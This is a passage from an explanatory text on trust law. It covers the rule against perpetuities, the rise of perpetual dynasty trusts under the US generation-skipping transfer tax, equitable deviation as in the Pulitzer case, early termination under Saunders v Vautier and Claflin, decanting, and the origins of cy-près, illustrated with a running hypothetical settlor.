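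The danger never materialised. When the last of the nine died in 1856, the fund had not reached £1 million, which implies growth of less than 1% a year. Sitkoff observes that an accumulating trust concentrates wealth only if it beats other investors, and that trustees paid fees and followed cautious investment rules. Benjamin Franklin's two charitable funds, of £1,000 each, also did poorly. After 200 years, Boston's was worth less than $5 million and Philadelphia's less than half that.

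American courts mostly follow the House of Lords and let trusts accumulate income for the perpetuities period. England abolished its limit on accumulation for private trusts in 2009 but kept one for charities, normally 21 years. A charity may last forever, but it can't keep saving its income beyond that limit instead of spending it on the public, unless a court or the Charity Commission has provided otherwise.

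Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron who was once among the eight richest Americans, used the common-law period to set the length of the trust in his will. He died in March 1919. According to Smith's *The Goose that Laid the Golden Egg*, he left one son $30,000 a year and most of his other children between $1,000 and $5,000. His cook got $1,000. The trust was to hold most of the estate until 21 years after the death of the last of his grandchildren who were alive when he died.

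That grandchild, Marion Landsill, died in November 1989, so the wait ended in November 2010, after more than 91 years. CBS News' *Millionaire's heirs get inheritance after 92 yrs* (2011) put the estate at $100 million to $110 million, for twelve heirs aged 19 to 94. Burt's six children, seven of his grandchildren and seventeen more distant descendants had missed out because they were ineligible or died too soon. However, several children and grandchildren received part of the fortune in 1920, $5 million in Minnesota leases, because that state did not allow so long a trust.

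Burt's will ended his heirs' wait, although the ABA Journal's *Perpetuities Rule Finally Ends $100M Waiting Game for Lumber Baron's Heirs* (2011) credits the rule. The rule would have let Burt choose a later date. The oldest heir, aged 94 in 2011, was already alive when Burt died, so Burt could have measured the wait by that life as well.

### Does the period match what a settlor can know?

According to Leach, the period let an owner provide for relatives "whom he personally knew" and for the next generation until it came of age. In Dukeminier and Krier's historical account, judges respected a father's opinion of his living sons, some of whom he might have good reason to keep away from the land, but he could have no opinion about people who did not yet exist. The Victorian reformer Arthur Hobhouse drew the same line and wrote that beyond it "the wisest judgment is constantly baffled by the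 course of events".

This fits the Earl of Arundel well, since he knew that Thomas was unlikely to marry and planned for Henry and Charles by name. It fits the finished rule badly, because the rule never required the settlor to know the people whose lives set the limit. English drafters used the lives of all Queen Victoria's living descendants. Dukeminier and Krier mention the American equivalent, twelve healthy babies. Thellusson knew his nine descendants, but he used their lives to measure how long the trust would last. Burt may have known his granddaughter Marion, but she outlived him by seventy years, and he could not have foreseen much about that time. The youngest of his eventual heirs was born more than seventy years after his death.

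The rule also defeats judgments that don't depend on knowing the beneficiary. Pardee can think that 21 is too young to receive a fortune without having met her grandchild.

The rationale explains why judges started by measuring the limit in lives better than it explains the limit they ended up with, which in practice is a cap of about a century. Dukeminier and Krier still regret the loss of the limit based on lives. They argue that no principle supports the number 90, so a legislature that has accepted it can easily pick a larger one, and they cite Washington's 150 years and Florida's 360. Waggoner had replied to earlier critics that most contingencies resolve long before the 90 years are up and that the unused years do no harm. Some settlors will certainly use all 90 years, but Thellusson and Burt show that people also stretched the limit when it was measured in lives.

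A fixed period is at least easy to check. Under the 2009 Act, English trustees of an older trust may switch to a fixed period of 100 years if they can't reasonably find out whether all the people whose lives set the trust's original time limit have died.

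## Perpetual trusts: how American states removed the time limit

Wellington Burt's heirs waited more than 91 years, close to the longest delay the old rule allowed. Most American states now let a private trust run for several centuries or forever. Their legislatures hardly discussed how long the dead should control property when they made this change. Dukeminier and Krier trace it mainly to a federal tax that Congress passed in 1986, because the tax's exemption made a trust more valuable the longer it could last.

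### A tax exemption with no end date

The federal estate tax applies to property that people can pass on when they die. Before 1986, a family could avoid it for generations by giving each heir only a life interest. Suppose a settlor leaves a fund in trust to a daughter for life, then to her son for life, then to his children. The settlor's estate may owe tax. But the daughter's right to the income ends when she dies, so she has nothing to pass on and her estate owes nothing on the fund. The same is true of her son, so the fund does not face estate tax again until his children die.

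Congress closed this gap with the generation-skipping transfer tax, a flat tax at the top estate tax rate (40% since 2013) on property that moves down a generation inside a trust or skips one. In the example, the trust would owe this tax when the daughter dies and again when her son dies.

Congress also gave each person an exemption, originally $1 million. Once a settlor uses it to cover a trust, the tax never applies to that trust, however much the fund grows. Some settlors put in a life insurance policy, which uses up little of the exemption and later pays out far more. Congress set no time limit because it relied on the rule against perpetuities, which nearly every state still had, to end these trusts. Waggoner (2014), in *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts*, calls this a blunder.

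A flexible trust can keep the exemption. The settlor can let the daughter redirect the fund among the settlor's descendants, as long as she can't give it to herself, her estate or her creditors. Each later generation can have the same power, so the trust may last forever and still leave many decisions to living people.

The exemption is now much larger. The tax act of 2025 set it at $15 million per person and made that amount "permanent", with yearly increases for inflation, according to Morgan Lewis' *IRS Announces Increased Gift and Estate Tax Exemption Amounts for 2026* (2025). The statute, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *GST exemption* (2024), ties the exemption to the amount a person can leave free of estate tax. That amount is $15.48 million for 2027, according to Almazora's *2027 tax brackets* (2026), and a married couple can shelter twice as much. A widow with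 ordinary savings, like Pardee, has no federal tax reason to want a perpetual trust.

### Why states competed for trusts

Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin had abolished the rule before 1986 for reasons unrelated to the tax. Lawyers later realized that the exemption let a trust in one of these states avoid the tax forever. A settlor who lived elsewhere could use South Dakota law by choosing it in the trust document, appointing a South Dakota bank as trustee and moving the shares into its custody. Families could not have done this when their wealth was mostly land.

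Delaware already had far more trust business than its population would suggest. It abolished the rule for trusts in 1995 because, according to the bill's official synopsis, the three earlier states had "a competitive advantage over Delaware" in attracting trust money. Alaska, Arizona, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio and Rhode Island followed between 1997 and 2000. The law professor Joel Dobris summed up the politics as "When the bankers want something, they get it." The stated purpose of New Jersey's bill was to let banks offer "dynasty trusts" like those available from banks elsewhere.

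The states had little to gain directly. None charges a fee when someone creates a private trust, and several of the leading ones don't tax the income of a trust that a nonresident sets up for other nonresidents. Local banks, trust companies and lawyers earn the money from these trusts, so they had a reason to lobby for removing the time limit. Few people had a reason to lobby against it, since the descendants who might dislike the terms did not exist yet.

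Legislatures changed the rule in several ways. Some abolished it outright, some abolished it only for trusts whose trustee can sell the property, and some replaced it with a very long period of years. A few, including Ohio's, let settlors opt out. An Ohio settlor must include a sentence in the trust document stating that the rule does not apply. Pardee's clause provides for her family "for as long as it lasts" but has no such sentence, so her trust probably remains subject to the rule.

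In 2014 Waggoner listed 27 states, plus the District of Columbia, that allowed trusts to last forever or for at least 360 years. Georgia (360 years), Connecticut (800) and Texas (300) have since allowed similarly long trusts, bringing the total to at least 30 states. Florida has raised its limit from 360 years to 1,000.

### How much money moved

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, tested whether repealing the rule against perpetuities attracted trust business. Nobody registers private trusts, so they could not count the perpetual ones directly. Instead, they used the annual reports that banks and other institutional trustees file with federal regulators, which give the total trust assets in each state. They compared the change in these totals in states that abolished the rule with the change over the same years in states that kept it, controlling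 for other changes in state law and the economy.

Through 2003, abolishing the rule raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20%, and its average account by about $200,000. Across the seventeen states that abolished it in that period, an estimated $100 billion or so moved, about a tenth of all reported trust assets, though the true figure could be well above or below that. States that taxed the income of out-of-state trusts saw no observable increase, which is consistent with customers trying to avoid tax.

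The $100 billion is not the value of perpetual trusts. Waggoner points out that a wealthy client who puts the exempt amount into a perpetual trust often moves a much larger fortune to the same trustee in non-exempt trusts. But the reports leave out the private trust companies that some very rich families set up for themselves, because these companies don't report to federal regulators.

### Do donors want control or a tax saving?

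Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin had abolished the rule against perpetuities before Congress enacted the generation-skipping transfer tax in 1986. If settlors wanted perpetual trusts in order to control their families, these states should have gained trust business before the tax. *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2006) used bank reports from that period and found no evidence that abolishing the rule had increased a state's trust business. It concluded that the tax started the movement to abolish the rule, but cautioned that the evidence came from only three states and that the early data had limitations.

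This is decent evidence that few people were looking for perpetual control before lawyers began recommending it. But it doesn't show that donors now care only about tax, because the data measure how much trust money was in each state, not what the trusts required. A trust that lets every generation redirect the fund looks the same in a bank's report as one that cuts off descendants who marry outside the church. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accept that some settlors want control for its own sake, and suspect that some demand would survive if Congress abolished the tax, because standard forms now make these trusts easy to set up.

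The tax explanation also has a problem with timing. Before 1986, a perpetual trust in South Dakota already avoided estate tax at each generation, with no cap on the amount. If a tax saving were enough to create demand, the money should have arrived earlier. The 1986 act may have mattered mainly because it drew attention to the advantage. Clients now had a limited exemption to use, their lawyers wanted to make it last, and banks had something to advertise.

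An exempt trust under the old rule would also avoid transfer taxes for about a century, so making it perpetual saves more tax only after that, when the beneficiaries are people the donor never met. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach calculate that if a grandchild is alive when the trust begins, the first generation to gain may be the donor's great-great-grandchildren. A donor who pays a lawyer to save tax for them must either care at least a little about distant descendants or not have thought about who benefits.

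Richard Nenno's book on Delaware dynasty trusts illustrates the tax saving with two funds of $1 million that both grow at 5% a year. After a century, the exempt fund would hold $131.5 million, while one that paid the tax every 25 years, at the 47% rate then in force, would hold $10.4 million. The difference does not measure the value of perpetuity, because an exempt trust under the old rule could also avoid most of those taxes. The totals also look larger than they are, because $131.5 million in a hundred years, discounted at the same 5%, is worth $1 million today.

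Hines (2013), in *How Important Are Perpetual Tax Savings?*, found that perpetual trusts have modest benefits. In representative cases, the benefits equal 9% to 25% of just one component of the cost, and they shrink as investment returns rise, contrary to what promoters claim. Hines agrees that the states that repealed the rule hold a lot of trust money, but concludes from tax returns that perpetual trusts probably account for little of it.

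This conflicts more with the usual reading of the $100 billion than with the study itself. Repeal could have attracted clients even if perpetual trusts held only a small part of the assets they moved to those states. The states had also adopted other policies to attract trusts. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach controlled for the ones they thought most important, but state totals can't show why a particular client came. The evidence that the 1986 tax set off the repeals is therefore much better than the evidence that perpetual trusts save families a great deal of money.

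### One fund and 450 descendants

Very few perpetual trusts have yet outlasted the old limit, so what happens to them later can only be projected. Waggoner assumes that each couple has two children, that generations are 25 years apart and that people live to 75. Under these assumptions, a settlor who starts with two children and four grandchildren has about 450 living descendants after 150 years, more than 7,000 after 250 and about 114,500 after 350.

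These numbers would be lower if distant cousins had children together and higher if people lived longer. Dividing the trust into separate funds for each branch of the family would not change the total number of beneficiaries.

Suppose such a settlor dies in 2027 and leaves $15.48 million in an exempt trust for all descendants equally, and the fund earns 3% a year after inflation, income tax and fees. The result in 2177 depends heavily on what the trustee does with that return.

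| Use of the 3% return | Fund in 2177, in 2027 dollars | Share per descendant |
|---|---|---|
| The trust saves all of it | $1.3 billion | $2.9 million |
| The trust saves all of it but pays a 40% tax every 25 years | $61 million | $135,000 |
| The trust pays out 2% and saves 1% | $69 million | $153,000 |
| The trust pays out all of it | $15.5 million | $34,000 |

In the first row, nobody has received anything for 150 years, yet each share is only slightly larger than the $2.6 million that each of the six original descendants could have had in 2027. The number of descendants doubles every 25 years, or grows by about 2.8% a year, so nearly all of the return is needed to keep each share from shrinking. In the last row, a descendant's income is about $1,000 a year. Thellusson's fund grew by less than 1% a year, so in a family growing this fast, each share would have shrunk even while the fund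 paid out nothing.

A settlor can avoid this dilution by favouring one line, such as the eldest child in each generation. That would keep the fortune together, much as the entail did, but it would leave out most of the family.

The people sharing the fund would also be strangers to the settlor and mostly to each other. Waggoner estimates that by the fourteenth generation, born about 300 years after the settlor's death, a descendant is about as closely related to the settlor as a randomly chosen member of the population. If Samuel Hinckley, who died in Massachusetts in 1662, had left a perpetual trust for his descendants, its beneficiaries would now include Barack Obama and the Bush family.

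Each of these beneficiaries could sue the trustee, who has to identify them all and treat them impartially. The trust document might not help much, because today's drafters can't know what will count as a family in 2350. English law did not authorise adoption until 1926, for example, so nobody drafting a trust in 1650 could have provided for adopted children. The bank the settlor chose will probably have merged or closed long before 2350.

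Many standard forms give descendants a way out by letting them direct their share of the fund to their own children outright. But money that leaves the trust loses its tax exemption, so each generation has a reason to keep the trust going even if it no longer suits anyone.

### State constitutions that forbid perpetuities

Some state constitutions ban perpetuities. North Carolina's says that "perpetuities and monopolies are contrary to the genius of a free state". In a 2014 article, *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, Steven Horowitz and Robert Sitkoff counted nine states with such bans. Five of them (Arizona, Nevada, North Carolina, Tennessee and Wyoming) had nevertheless passed statutes allowing perpetual or centuries-long trusts. Texas, which also has a ban, later allowed trusts to last up to 300 years.

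Whether the bans void these trusts depends on what "perpetuity" means. If it means property that nobody can sell, the bans don't void most modern trusts, because the trustee can sell the trust's assets and buy others. The North Carolina Court of Appeals took roughly this view in 2010, in *Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Co. v. Benson*, and upheld the state's statute. Horowitz and Sitkoff argue that the bans were aimed at the entail and anything that has the same effect. A perpetual trust keeps wealth in a family line and gives each generation only a limited interest, so on their reading it is unconstitutional even if the trustee can sell every asset.

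Their reading fits the history better, because people objected to the entail partly for keeping land off the market and partly for letting one owner decide for every later one. A trustee's power of sale solves only the first problem. The North Carolina decision does not bind courts in other states, so a settlor who relies on another state's statute is taking a risk.

Four of the five states that Horowitz and Sitkoff identified limited trusts to a fixed number of years, from 360 in Tennessee to 1,000 in Wyoming. A trustee could argue that a trust with an end date isn't perpetual, but that is hard to accept when the trust would outlast most governments. Nevada voters refused in 2002 to repeal the state's constitutional ban on perpetuities, but the legislature allowed 365-year trusts in 2005.

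Settlors can avoid much of the problem by creating the trust in South Dakota or Delaware, which have no such ban. But a court in the settlor's home state might still have to decide whether to recognise the trust, and Horowitz and Sitkoff argue that it should not do so if that state's constitution forbids perpetuities.

### Proposals to end the exemption

Congress could remove the tax advantage without changing state property law. President Obama's budgets for 2012 and 2013 proposed ending a trust's exemption 90 years after its creation. Amato (2013), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, thought the proposal was unlikely to pass and noted that hardly anyone paid attention to it except investment publications, which advised readers to create perpetual trusts before the law changed. The 2015 budget repeated the proposal, but Congress did not act on it.

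Waggoner thought 90 years was too long. In 2010 the American Law Institute had voted unanimously to call the movement towards perpetual trusts "ill advised", and it proposed a limit based on generations instead. A court could modify a trust that outlasted the settlor and every beneficiary no more than two generations younger than the settlor. This comes closer than a fixed period to limiting settlors to providing for people they might know.

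Practitioners replied to Waggoner on Mondaq (2012) that limits on the length of trusts have always been a matter of state property law. This is true but a weak argument for the tax exemption, because a state that lets a trust last 1,000 years doesn't oblige Congress to leave it untaxed for that long.

The Biden administration later proposed limiting the exemption to beneficiaries who were alive when the trust began or are no more than two generations below the settlor. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a limit of 50 years. Congress has enacted none of these proposals. According to Waggoner, this is because the government isn't losing any revenue yet, since an ordinary trust from the 1990s would still be exempt today. The loss will begin towards the end of this century, when perpetual trusts from the 1990s pass the old limit of about 100 years. The 2025 act raised the exemption and left its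 duration unlimited.

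## Equitable deviation: changing a private trust's terms when circumstances change

Suppose Pardee's family trust had also said that Carl must never sell her shares in the local glassworks, which had paid a good dividend for forty years. Ten years after her death, the glassworks loses its main customer and stops paying the dividend. Walt loses his income, and the shares are falling in value. Pardee can no longer change the instruction, but Carl can ask a court for equitable deviation, which lets a judge change a trust's terms so that it still serves its purpose in circumstances the settlor did not foresee.

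The judge first looks for a circumstance that Pardee did not anticipate. Cooper notes in *Empty Promises* (2008) that the Restatement (Third) of Trusts uses the phrase "unanticipated circumstances" to cover both later changes and facts that already existed but that the settlor didn't know. If the glassworks was already insolvent when Pardee signed her will and she didn't know it, Carl could rely on that.

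The judge then considers how the term affects the trust's purpose. The law firm Holland & Knight (2009) sets out the common-law doctrine for private trusts in Texas. Under the older test, obeying the term had to "defeat or substantially impair" the purpose. That wording comes from the 1959 Restatement's rule for charitable trusts, as quoted by Lopez (2009) in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*. The newer test is easier to meet because the change only has to "further the purposes of the trust". Under it, Carl would not have to show that the fund was close to ruin.

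The change also has to be one that Pardee would probably have made. If Carl sold the shares and bought a mixed portfolio, Walt would have an income again. Giving Walt the whole fund would help him too, but it would leave nothing for his children, whom Pardee also wanted to provide for.

The main difficulty is deciding what the purpose was. If Pardee wanted to support her family, the ban on selling has become an obstacle, but if she wanted to keep the glassworks in local hands, a sale would defeat her purpose. Testators rarely write down which of two aims mattered more, because they expect to achieve both.

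### Managing the property and deciding who gets it

Lawyers distinguish a trust's administrative terms, which govern how the trustee manages the property, from its dispositive terms, which settle who receives money, how much and when. As Lopez describes the traditional doctrine, deviation reaches only administrative terms. A judge who lets Carl sell shares takes nothing away from any beneficiary, at least on paper. A judge who lets Carl spend principal on Walt's nursing care is spending money that Pardee left to Walt's children. (Courts also use deviation for charitable trusts, where they often confuse it with cy-près.)

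The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute from 2000, removed this limit for private trusts. Maine's version of § 412, *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances*, lets a court modify "administrative or dispositive terms", or end the trust, if this will further the trust's purposes in circumstances the settlor did not anticipate. The court must follow the settlor's "probable intention" as far as practicable. Ohio has also adopted the Code. If Walt had a stroke at fifty and the trust's income covered only half his nursing bills, a judge could let Carl use principal, provided the evidence suggested that Pardee would have put her son's care ahead of her grandchildren's inheritance.

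The two categories overlap in practice. If Carl sells shares in growing companies to buy bonds that pay more income, he has made only an administrative change, but Walt gets more now and Walt's children will probably get less later.

A power to change dispositive terms can also extend the settlor's control. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, estate planners often use deviation to lengthen trusts that settlors wrote to comply with the rule against perpetuities. Weisbord, whose article the review discusses, argues that courts should not extend a trust past the limit in force when it began. He also wants the Code's drafters to make clear that courts can't add beneficiaries whom the original document did not identify.

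### Joseph Pulitzer's ban on selling the *World*

The newspaper publisher Joseph Pulitzer died in 1911, leaving his shares in two companies in a trust that his three sons came to run. They could sell the shares in the St. Louis company, which published the *Post-Dispatch*. But he wrote that this power did not extend "under any circumstances whatever" to shares in the Press Publishing Company, which published the *World*, the *Sunday World* and the *Evening World* in New York. He charged his sons and descendants with continuing the *World* as a public institution run "from motives higher than mere gain", and wrote that he had sacrificed his "health and strength" for it.

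The three New York papers lost an average of $812,000 a year from 1926 to 1930. In 1930 they lost almost $2 million, even after cutting costs by $1.25 million, and they were forecast to lose $2.5 million in 1931. The company's reserves would last three months at most. The decline had begun at least two years before the 1929 crash, and the specialists the trustees hired had not reversed it. The trustees asked the New York Surrogate's Court, which handles estates, to let them sell. The adult beneficiaries agreed. Fourteen of the fifteen people then in line to receive the fund when the trust ended were children, represented by two special guardians.

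The trustees offered the court narrow grounds for allowing the sale, such as that Pulitzer had forbidden them to sell the shares but not the newspapers the company owned. Foley saw some merit in these arguments but decided *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* (1931) on a broader ground. He held that a court may protect beneficiaries from serious loss in an emergency even if the will prohibits a sale. He reasoned that Pulitzer's "dominant purpose" must have been to give his children a fair income and pass the fund on intact. He concluded that a man of Pulitzer's business ability could not have wanted the papers to continue "from mere vanity" until the whole asset was gone.

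Foley also had precedents. In 1893 a New York judge had approved the sale of the *New York Times* even though George Jones, a major shareholder, had directed his executors not to sell his shares while his trust lasted. A Kentucky court had let trustees sell a business that Prohibition had made unprofitable, even though the testator had told them to continue it.

Pulitzer's words are hard to reconcile with this account of his purpose. In a single paragraph he let his trustees sell one company but not the other, and he put the *World* above profit. Someone who rules out a sale "under any circumstances whatever" has arguably thought about bad circumstances. Foley's reasoning is strained on this point. He wrote that Pulitzer expected the papers to flourish, but also that Pulitzer must have considered that they might become entirely unprofitable. The second claim supports the idea that Pulitzer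 implicitly meant to allow a sale in an emergency, but it makes it harder to call the emergency unforeseen.

The decision is easier to defend on the facts. With three months of reserves left, the trustees could not have kept the *World* going by obeying the ban. The family would have lost its money and probably the paper as well. This defence wouldn't apply to a newspaper that broke even but earned less than other investments, because the ban would still be achieving what Pulitzer asked for.

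It also doesn't settle who should have bought the papers. A group of veteran employees had made a rival offer, and Pulitzer might have preferred them to a higher bidder. The seller was a company with other shareholders, so Foley held that he had no power to choose between offers or approve the contract, and he left the choice to the company's directors.

The sale undid other parts of the will. Editors and managers of the *World* lost their right to a share of the trust's income. Pulitzer's children had been able to choose who would eventually receive the company's shares. Foley (1934), in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, held that this power had ended too, because it was tied to a plan for the family to keep publishing the papers, which "economic necessity" had destroyed.

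Other courts have since overridden instructions to keep particular property. In 2006 the Vermont Supreme Court approved a trust's sale of a family's vacation home, despite an instruction to keep it, because the trust needed cash.

### Instructions that were unwise from the start

Another provision of Section 412 allows a court to change a term, but only an administrative one, if keeping it would be "impracticable or wasteful" or would impair the trust's administration. The court doesn't have to find that anything unexpected has happened, and the provision doesn't mention what the settlor would have wanted.

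Cooper objects to this provision and the theory behind it. He associates the theory with John Langbein, who helped draft the Code. The Code requires a trust's terms to be for the benefit of its beneficiaries, and Langbein reads this as an objective standard. Langbein imagines a retired IBM employee who leaves a trust invested entirely in IBM shares and forbids the trustee to diversify, because the company was good to him and "you just cannot do better". A single stock carries about twice the risk of a diversified portfolio and is unlikely to outperform it. Langbein would let the court set aside the instruction as "objectively stupid", even if the settlor had anticipated everything that happened.

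Cooper would also set it aside, but as a mistake, because this settlor wants to make his family richer and has chosen a bad way to do it. Cooper contrasts him with a founder who orders the trustee to keep the family business to honour its name, while admitting that the family could make more money by selling it. Because that founder is not mistaken about the finances, Cooper would enforce the order until circumstances changed, perhaps because the relatives who worked in the business had died or left. He relies partly on a remark by Dukeminier and Krier that settlors would rather keep a trust's "beneficial purposes" than terms that no longer fit them.

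Cooper predicts that if courts went further, lawyers would put the business in a partnership and give the trust only a share of the partnership. The trustee would then have no say over what the partnership did with its assets. This seems likely, since settlors readily moved their trusts to states that allowed perpetual ones. Rich settlors could therefore escape Langbein's rule, but that doesn't show that beneficiaries are better off without it.

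Cooper would delete the provision on wasteful terms or replace it with Missouri's version, which allows a change only if it furthers the trust's purposes. Ohio has addressed the wider dispute by defining the beneficiaries' benefit according to the settlor's terms and letting settlors opt out of the benefit requirement. Pardee's ban on selling the glassworks would therefore be safer from Langbein's argument in Ohio than in most states that have adopted the Code.

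Gallanis (2026) reports in *Time for a New Restatement* that the American Law Institute is considering a new Restatement of trusts, which he suggested to its director in February 2025. He says it could be combined with a new Restatement on wills and other gifts.

### Who may end a trust early

Sometimes the beneficiaries want the money rather than better terms, and the trust's circumstances are exactly what the settlor expected. English and American courts treat this request very differently.

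The English rule comes from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841). A testator left stock in the East India Company on trust for a child, with the income to accumulate until he was 25. At 21, then the age of majority, the beneficiary asked for the whole fund and received it. *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* (Wilde, 2023) explains that lawyers now take the case to stand for a broader rule. Under that rule, the beneficiaries can end a trust, whatever its terms, if they are all mentally capable adults, are together entitled to the whole fund and all agree.

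Judges have usually reasoned that the property already belongs to the beneficiaries, so the settlor can't keep telling them what to do with it. The judge who first decided *Saunders* later argued, more practically, that making a beneficiary wait only costs him money, because he can still raise cash by selling his right to the money at a discount. At a 10% discount rate, a right to $100,000 in four years would fetch about $68,000.

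A settlor can't exclude the rule by forbidding beneficiaries to use it. But if Pardee had named Ruth to receive the fund if Walt died before forty, Walt would need her agreement to collect it early. Children and people not yet born can't consent, so the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 lets an English court consent for them. The court generally can't consent for an adult who refuses.

American courts departed from the English rule in *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), where Justice Field wrote for the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. Wilbur Claflin left his son Adelbert a third of the remainder of his personal estate, to be paid as $10,000 at 21, $10,000 at 25 and the balance at 30. Adelbert received the first payment and sued for the rest before he turned 25. Nobody else had any interest in the money, so he would have won in England. Field refused to order early payment, because "nothing has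 happened which the testator did not anticipate". He accepted that Adelbert could sell his interest and that his creditors could take it, but thought the delay still had some use, since Adelbert was less likely to spend money that the trustees were holding.

Under the doctrine that grew out of this case, even unanimous beneficiaries can't end or change a trust if doing so would defeat a "material purpose" of the settlor. In a 2023 review for Jotwell, Horton reports that many judges still treat a spendthrift clause, which stops beneficiaries from selling their interests, as a material purpose, despite the Uniform Trust Code's attempt to relax the doctrine. A settlor can therefore make a trust much harder to end by adding one standard clause. The Massachusetts Legislature has enacted § 412 since the case, but it would not have helped Adelbert, who objected only to his father's plan, which was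 working as intended.

Lawyers in both countries have some doubts about their rule. In 1895 the House of Lords considered the English rule too well established to question but left its basis uncertain. Wilde argues, against the usual view, that English courts have some discretion to refuse requests to end a trust early. New Zealand put the rule into its Trusts Act 2019, and Anthony Grant's *Saunders v Vautier is bad law and should be repealed* argues that this contradicts the Act's general concern for settlors' purposes. An older study for the Alberta Law Reform Institute considered a compromise in which a court would have to approve every early ending.

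The American rule works better for a young man who might waste his inheritance than for a family of sixty-year-olds whose parents' instructions no longer suit anyone. The difference between the American and English rules may matter less for a perpetual trust, because even the English rule requires every beneficiary to agree, and such a trust may have hundreds, many of them children or not yet born.

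### Decanting into a new trust

A trustee can sometimes change a trust's terms without a judge's approval or the beneficiaries' consent. In *Put Decanting to Work to Give Breath to Trust Purpose*, Levin and Flubacher describe decanting, in which a trustee who has the power to pay principal to a beneficiary uses it to move the assets into a new trust instead. The trustee writes different terms for the new trust and leaves the old one empty. The usual justification is that a trustee who could give the beneficiary everything outright may take the smaller step of giving it to another trust for the same person.

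New York passed the first decanting statute in 1992, according to Chambers' *Sour Grapes When Decanting Gives Rise to Litigation*. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Decanting Structuring to Minimize Disputes* counts thirty-seven states that now have one. A typical statute applies to a trustee who has "absolute power" to spend the principal. Pardee told Carl to pay Walt the income but gave Carl no power over the principal, so Carl could not use such a statute. A trust is therefore harder to decant when its settlor gave the trustee little discretion.

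Massachusetts courts have allowed decanting without a statute. In *Ferri v. Powell-Ferri*, trustees decanted a 1983 trust in 2011 by moving substantially all its assets into a new one (Abati and Lumpau 2017). The dispute arose from the beneficiary's divorce. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2017) held that the trustees had the power to do this. It also had to decide whether to consider a sworn statement from the settlor about what he had intended, which nobody can obtain from Pardee.

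Decanting is cheaper than a lawsuit and useful for updating old terms, but a trustee could also use it to defeat the settlor's plan. The Kansas Judicial Council (2023) acknowledged both points when it recommended a uniform act with safeguards. Trustees must still act in good faith and follow the trust's purposes, though a court might not check until someone complains. *Decanting and Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (Krakoff, 2025) describes a New Hampshire case in which two brothers challenged a decanting of their family's trust. The court undid the decanting and ordered a trustee to pay $3.225 million. Settlors who don't want to rely on the trustee's judgment can appoint a separate overseer with power to amend the terms.

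### Do precise instructions wear out faster?

Pennell and Weisbord, in *Trust Alteration and the Dead Hand Paradox* (2023), argue that the more specific a settlor's restrictions are, the less likely they are to last. Horton's review gives two examples. A trust may require income payments that disqualify a sick beneficiary from Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes. Or it may forbid the sale of shares in a company that becomes obsolete. Suppose Pardee was choosing between these clauses:

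> A. Carl shall pay Walt $2,000 on the first of every month, and shall never sell my shares in the glassworks.
>
> B. Carl shall spend whatever he thinks right on Walt's support, and shall invest the fund prudently.

Over the next forty years, prices rise by 3% a year, the glassworks fails and Walt becomes seriously ill. Under clause A, the monthly payment is eventually worth about $610 in today's money. A court would probably let Carl sell the shares, as in *Pulitzer*. Raising the payment is a dispositive change, so Carl would have to rely on § 412, and a judge might reply that everyone anticipates inflation. If the payments made Walt lose his Medicaid, Carl would have to go to court again to stop them. Under clause B, Carl could deal with all three problems himself.

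The paradox holds for these two clauses, but precision alone doesn't cause it. Wilbur Claflin's instructions were exact to the dollar, and they survived a determined challenge from Adelbert, the only person they affected. They had less than ten years to run and depended only on Adelbert's birthdays. Clause A depends on prices, a company and the rules of a government programme, and any of these could change within forty years.

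Clause B lasts partly because it contains so few of Pardee's decisions. By the end, Carl will probably have died, and a successor who never met her will be deciding what is right for Walt. Clause A may also stay in force long after it stops being useful, because someone has to pay a lawyer before a judge can change it, and Walt would have only $2,000 a month to live on.

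## Cy-près: replacing a charitable purpose that has failed

Cy-près is a court's power to replace a charitable purpose that has failed with one close to it. The name comes from a Norman French phrase for "as near as possible". Ryan (2023), in *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine*, gives a Roman case as one of the earliest recorded examples. A city in the Roman Empire received a legacy to pay for yearly games in the donor's memory, but games of that kind were illegal. The jurist Modestinus thought it would be unjust for the heirs to get the money back, so he recommended that they and the leading citizens look for another, lawful way to preserve the donor's memory. His answer survives in Justinian's Digest, a sixth-century collection of Roman legal writing.

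Pardee's evening class in bookkeeping may one day need the same treatment if, for example, nobody enrolls for five years. A court can use equitable deviation to change how the bank runs the class, such as by moving it from the library to a school. To replace bookkeeping with another subject, the bank needs cy-près, and traditionally it must show three things. The original purpose must have become unlawful, impossible or impracticable (many states now add "wasteful"). Pardee must have had a wider charitable intent, meaning she would rather the money go to a similar cause than have the gift fail. And the new purpose must be close to the old one.

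The requirement of a wider intent can lead to litigation. *Beyond Donor Intent* explains that the money usually goes back to the donor's estate if that intent can't be proved. If the bank can't prove it, Walt could inherit the $200,000, so he has a reason to argue that his mother cared only about bookkeeping.

### Why early American courts rejected cy-près

Medieval English donors often gave to charity for the good of their souls. According to a treatise Ryan quotes, the idea behind cy-près was that if a man could buy a place in heaven with his gift, he shouldn't lose it because of an unforeseen obstacle to carrying out his instructions.

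The Lord Chancellor came to exercise two powers under the name cy-près. Acting for the king, he could redirect a gift for an illegal religious purpose without regard to what the donor wanted. In *Da Costa v. De Pas* (1754), money left for an assembly to read Jewish law went to a Christian chapel at a foundling hospital. Acting as a judge, he had to stay as close to the donor's plan as he could. John Snell, who died in 1679, left land to send Scotsmen to Oxford on condition that they become clergymen and return to Scotland, where the established church was then Episcopal. After Scotland became Presbyterian, the court kept the scholarships and eventually dropped the requirement to enter the clergy. In another case, leprosy had almost disappeared from England, so the court gave a leper hospital's income to a general infirmary, which had to give preference to lepers.

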